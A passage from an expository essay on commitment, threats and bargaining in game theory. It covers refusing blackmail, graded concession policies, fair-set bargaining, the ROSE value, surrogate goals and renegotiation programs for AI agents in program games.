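They could also enforce it themselves. A program could run its opponent against "always do nothing", devastate the opponent if it does any harm there, and otherwise do nothing. This program respects the default rule, and two copies of it do nothing to each other. It is almost the reverse of the earlier program, which devastated opponents that would not harm a passive player. Each program is a best reply to itself, but when the two different programs meet, both play D and each player gets −12.

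## Refusing threats and reducing their harm

An agent that can't get others to accept a restriction can still adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, in the hope of deterring them. If another agent threatens it anyway, the agents may be able to limit the damage by replacing the threatened harm with something milder.

### Never giving in

The argument for refusing threats is that a threat that can't succeed isn't worth making. Suppose a crime boss knows a mayor's secrets and could demand money for keeping them. If she pays, he gains 20 and she loses 10. If she refuses and he exposes her, she loses 100 and he loses 1. If he demands nothing, both get 0. He gains by threatening her if he expects her to pay, but if he is certain she will refuse, he can only lose 1 by making the threat, so he leaves her alone.

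Refusing helps the mayor only by changing what the boss does beforehand. Once he has made the demand and is bound to carry out his threat, she loses 100 by refusing and only 10 by paying. She therefore needs a policy of refusing that she won't reconsider. In a fanciful version of the story, a hypnotist makes her permanently unable to give in to blackmail, and she broadcasts the session.

The boss can use hypnosis too. On election night, before the mayor has seen her hypnotist, he sends her a video of himself being hypnotised so that he must expose any mayor who doesn't pay, whether or not she has been hypnotised. Hypnosis would now only commit her to losing 100. As with the baron and the countess, each could then claim to have committed first. The argument for refusing assumes that the threatener adapts to the victim, but gives no reason why the victim shouldn't have to adapt instead.

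One can even describe the mayor's refusal as a threat that both will suffer if the boss makes a demand. A boss who never gives in to threats would then make his demand anyway. Rejecting this description requires a default outcome in which the boss demands nothing, and the choice of default is disputed.

### Giving in just rarely enough

A victim that always refuses loses a lot if a threat comes anyway, perhaps because the threatener misjudged it. Yudkowsky has proposed a graded policy that reduces this loss, in which the victim gives in at random, just rarely enough that the threatener would have done better by accepting a fair outcome.

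Let w be the threatener's payoff if the other agent gives in, c its payoff if it carries out the threat, and f its payoff from the fair outcome. If the other agent gives in with probability p, the threatener expects pw + (1 − p)c. This is less than f if

p < (f − c)/(w − c).

Take a game of chicken in which a crash yields −100 for each driver. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, they get 0. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2, so 2 is a fair share. If one driver has committed to going straight, the limit on p is (2 + 100)/(5 + 100) = 102/105, or about 0.971. An opponent who swerves with probability 0.97 leaves the committed driver with

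0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85,

slightly less than the fair share. The opponent averages −3.97, compared with −100 from never swerving.

The same rule works for unfair offers. If two people are dividing $10 and consider an equal split fair, someone who is offered $4 can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer, who wants to keep $6, then expects slightly less than the $5 from an equal split. An offer of $1 can be accepted with a probability slightly below 5/9, which is still more than half the time. People with different ideas of fairness can therefore reach an agreement most of the time without rewarding anybody for exaggerating their fair share.

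How often an agent can give in without making threats profitable depends mainly on what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. The baron would lose 100 by exposing his affair with the countess and would gain 10 if she pays, so she can pay with any probability below 100/110, or about 91%. The crime boss would lose only 1 and would gain 20, so the mayor can pay with a probability of at most 1/21, or about 5%. If the threatener would lose nothing by carrying out the threat, the victim can't give in at all. An agent that doesn't know the threatener's payoffs is safest always refusing, especially since basing the probability of giving in on threateners' losses gives them a reason to exaggerate those losses.

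### Refusal in the harm game

Suppose the other player in the harm game has already submitted the program that hurts exact copies of itself and devastates everyone else. A lone refuser who does nothing gets −10, while the punisher gets −2. The punisher would get −4 if the refuser complied, so refusal does not deter it.

The crime boss wants the mayor to comply, so her refusal denies him what he wants. But in the harm game, complying means hurting the threatener, so neither player wants it. The graded policy has no gain to remove here, because even if the victim always complied, the threatener would get −4 instead of 0. Each player keeps up their threat because the other would punish them for dropping it.

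A refuser could make the punisher worse off by playing D in return. Both would then get −12, but the refuser would be using a threat of its own and would lose 2 more than if it did nothing.

But if the other side can see the refusal before it chooses a policy, its best reply is also to do nothing, and both get 0.

| Situation | Agent's payoff | Other side's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The hurtful program is in place and the agent complies | −4 | −4 |
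| The hurtful program is in place and the agent does nothing | −10 | −2 |
| The hurtful program is in place and the agent plays D | −12 | −12 |
| The other side sees the refusal before choosing | 0 | 0 |

A threatener could also commit first, but it would gain nothing by doing so in the harm game alone. If the players also have something to divide, committing first may be an advantage, as in other commitment races.

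### Whether other agents will adapt

Some decision theorists expect capable agents to avoid destructive threats because each will insist on a fair share and reject unfair demands in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this policy solves the problem only if nearly all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining adopt it, or if the rest choose their policies as best replies to it.

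DiGiovanni doubts that other agents will reliably choose best replies. An agent that insists on a fair share doesn't adapt its policy to its opponent's, because the opponent could exploit an agent that adapts. The opponent can reason the same way and commit to a large demand without first learning the other agent's policy.

He also does not expect agents to adopt the same policy just because they accept the same decision theory. They may start with different beliefs, model the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence. They may also have learned to bargain against different opponents, and a method that works well against one population can work badly against another.

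In the chicken example, whether a driver gains by committing to go straight depends on how many others always give way. The committed driver averages 1.85 against a follower of the graded policy, which is 0.15 less than the fair share, and gets 5 against someone who always gives way, which is 3 more than the fair share. If nobody else insists on going straight, committing beats the fair share on average once more than about 5% of drivers always give way. That threshold would rise to about 71% if followers of the policy swerved with probability 0.9 instead of 0.97, but they would then average −10.9 against a committed driver instead of −3.97.

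Two drivers who crash because both committed not to swerve will wish they had agreed to toss a coin. DiGiovanni points out that their regret doesn't make the commitments irrational, because each driver may have judged the risk worth taking without knowing what the other would do. Like Soto, he thinks updateless choice doesn't remove this uncertainty, since two agents that ignore each other's demands are back to choosing simultaneously.

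A commenter replied that an agent might read its opponent's source code and find that the opponent rejects high demands, or learn from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair ones. DiGiovanni answered that an agent making a high demand can likewise expect its opponent to read its code and give way. Insisting on fairness against everyone is also risky if some agents have already committed to high demands. He still expects fair demands to be more common, since more agents will accept them. He also thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but he rejects the claim that rationality alone guarantees this.

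### Bargaining rules that resist threats

Agents that refuse threats still need a rule for what to agree on instead. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and colleagues propose one in *Cooperative Oracles* (2017). Each agent names a *fair set*, the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, though these may include outcomes in which it exploits others. The rule keeps only the outcomes in every agent's fair set, then picks one that no other remaining outcome Pareto-dominates.

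Each agent's set of fair outcomes must include at least one response to anything the others might do, and these responses must satisfy a form of continuity as the others' behaviour changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist, then guarantees that at least one outcome belongs to every agent's fair set.

In one example, two players of a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate with probabilities p and q, and their payoffs are 2q − p and 2p − q, respectively. If each player objects only to the other getting more than it does, the fair set is p ≤ q for the first player and q ≤ p for the second. These sets overlap where p = q, and the best outcome there is for both to cooperate with certainty, which gives each a payoff of 1.

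In another example, each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every unit by which a player falls short of 1.1, it insists that the other get 0.1 less than 0.8. By symmetry, each ends up with a payoff u that satisfies

u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u), so u = 0.69/0.9, or about 0.77.

The disagreement about fairness lowers each player's payoff by 0.23, but both still do much better than the 0 they would get from mutual defection. A player who inflated its demand to this level against someone who insisted only on equality would also get 0.77, rather than the 1 it could have had by asking for equality too.

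In the harm game, the rule selects N,N whenever both players consider it fair, because every other outcome is worse for both. But an agent may declare that an outcome is fair only if that agent plays H. The rule allows this because the agent can always respond with H. Two such agents would get −4 each. The rule therefore prevents mutual blackmail only among agents whose ideas of fairness don't require it.

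The rule can also select bad outcomes when there is a bystander. Suppose a third player has no actions but prefers whatever lowers the other two players' combined payoff. Every outcome is then Pareto-optimal, because raising the first two players' combined payoff makes the third worse off, so the rule might even select mutual defection. A later part of *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the rule to handle such players.

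Other rules specify how the agents divide what they can gain together. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, note that the major variable-threat solutions coincide for two players who know each other's payoffs and can transfer them. That solution splits the largest available total equally, then adjusts the shares according to how well each side would do in a contest. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes this contest as one in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's, so each side gains from being able to hurt the other.

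Alice's button from the earlier discussion of baselines shows the effect. Pressing it destroys Bob's $10,000 and costs her $500. In the contest she would press it, because she would rather end $500 behind Bob than $10,000 behind. The solution gives her $4,750, which is half of the $10,000 minus half of the $500 difference, and she gets it only because she could have destroyed Bob's money.

Diffractor designed an alternative called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", to remove this reward. For two players who can pay each other, it works as follows:

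1. A random draw decides which player goes first.
2. The first player chooses an action and pays the second just enough to make it choose what is best for the pair. The second must do as well as it would have done by acting only for itself, and the first keeps the rest.
3. The second player can then offer to coordinate on the best outcome overall. It guarantees the first player the amount from step 2 and keeps everything else.
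4. Each player's value is its average over the two possible orders.

If T is the largest total available, and S₁ and S₂ are the most that players 1 and 2 can each keep by going first, player 1's value is ½(S₁ + T − S₂). In the button example, T is $10,000. Alice can't keep anything by going first, because pressing the button lowers the total by $10,500 and Bob's payoff by only $10,000. Bob can keep the full $10,000 by going first, because Alice wouldn't press the button if she were acting only for herself. Her value is therefore ½(0 + 10,000 − 10,000) = 0.

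More generally, giving players buttons that destroy other players' payoffs without reducing their own doesn't change any player's ROSE value. Diffractor notes that this holds however powerful the buttons are, even if one player's is much stronger than the other's. The ROSE value also gives each player at least the payoff that player could guarantee itself. In the harm game, it gives both players 0.

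This protection covers only threats that the threatener wouldn't want to carry out. If Alice changed her preferences so that ruining Bob was worth $3,000 to her, her ROSE value would be $3,000. So an agent that can choose what its later versions want could still profit from threats.

When players can't pay each other, a game may also have several ROSE outcomes, and the players then have to bargain over which to choose. Diffractor suggests applying the method again to that dispute and expects repeated rounds to bring the players close to agreement quickly, but has not proved this. The ROSE value also remains vulnerable to some conditional threats. Diffractor later reported finding a rule that provably avoids this problem, though much of the work on it was unfinished.

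### Replacing the threatened harm

These rules help only if both sides accept them. A *safe Pareto improvement* is less ambitious, since the agents can keep their incompatible demands and their different ideas of fairness. They change only what happens when bargaining fails. Formally, it is a function f that changes a set of policies p so that

uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every agent i and every p,

with at least one agent doing strictly better in some case. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who send delegates to bargain for them.

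One way to reduce the harm is to simulate the conflict. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory can hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as a war would. If they agree on those chances, both avoid the losses of fighting and neither gives up any bargaining power.

Another method uses a *surrogate goal*. An agent visibly comes to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that others will threaten that instead. It must give in to the new threats as often as it would have given in to the old ones. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes this method in a 2026 research agenda.

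Suppose the countess comes to hate the idea of the baron painting a blue circle on his gate as much as she hates exposure. Exposing the affair would lose the baron 100, but she would pay just as readily if he threatened to paint the circle and burn 99 of his own money. He slightly prefers this new threat because he would lose 99 instead of 100 if he had to carry it out. By her original standards, she would then lose nothing. The threat has to include burning the money because a much cheaper one would encourage him to make threats more often or demand more.

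Surrogate goals can't help two players who are already at H,H in the harm game. Neither player ever carries out the threat to play D, so making D milder would change nothing. The harm comes from obeying the threats, and any remedy has to replace H,H.

### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025; first released in 2024) describes programs that can do this. A *renegotiation program* contains an ordinary default program and a rule for improving on bad outcomes. If its opponent also renegotiates, it works out what their two default programs would do against each other. If both rules propose the same improvement on that outcome, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, each acts as its default program would.

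In one example, two AI assistants have to choose a meeting time for their employers. The first slot gives the employers payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives 1 and 3, and the third gives 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own employer's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. If both assistants renegotiate, they can settle on the third slot instead.

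DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about players' beliefs, at least one of each player's best programs guarantees it a minimum payoff if the other player chooses in the same way. This minimum is the player's lowest payoff in any Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The players don't need to predict each other correctly or agree in advance on an improvement.

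Macé and colleagues explain the result in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* with two countries that dispute a territory worth 100. A war would leave each 50 worse off. The worst efficient outcome for either country is to concede the entire territory and get 0, so both can safely agree to a fallback of 0 each if their demands conflict. A country that demands too much then gets no more than if it had conceded everything, so the fallback doesn't encourage larger demands. A more generous fallback might, which is why the theorem can't guarantee more than this minimum.

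The assumptions matter because an agent could lose by agreeing to a fallback. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems, Clippy and Friendly, that could adopt a procedure for avoiding destructive conflict. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if conflict remains possible, but expects Friendly to demand more once the danger has gone, so it refuses to take part. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands if Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise.

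Friendly needs an agent to demand the same whether or not its counterpart joins, a property the Center on Long-Term Risk calls *participation independence*. This may not be enough, because an agent might demand 60% in both cases even though it would have demanded only 50% had it known from the start that its counterpart would refuse.

The agenda also identifies a flaw in the 2024 construction. One of its programs offers a fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional seems to solve this, but the Center on Long-Term Risk has not yet formally confirmed this. The published proof also assumes that the agents commit simultaneously and can verify each other's programs exactly.

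If the theorem's assumptions held in the harm game, it would rule out the blackmail. The only efficient outcome is N,N, so the guaranteed minimum is 0 for each player. Two renegotiation programs whose defaults lead to H,H would both propose doing nothing and carry it out.

However, the theorem requires each player to be certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. If two programs fail to renegotiate, each must treat the other exactly as it would have treated the other's default program. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this assumption plausible because a program that is willing to renegotiate acts like its default when its opponent is unwilling.

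The program that compares texts violates this assumption. Suppose one player adds a renegotiation rule to its copy of the hurtful program while the other keeps the original. The modified program still plays H, as its default would, but the other plays D because the text has changed. The player who offered to renegotiate gets −11 instead of −4. Renegotiation can end blackmail between programs that respond only to how an opponent behaves towards them, but it can't help a player who adds the rule alone when the opponent punishes any change to the text. Both players would have to add the rule at the same time, or before either submitted the hurtful program.
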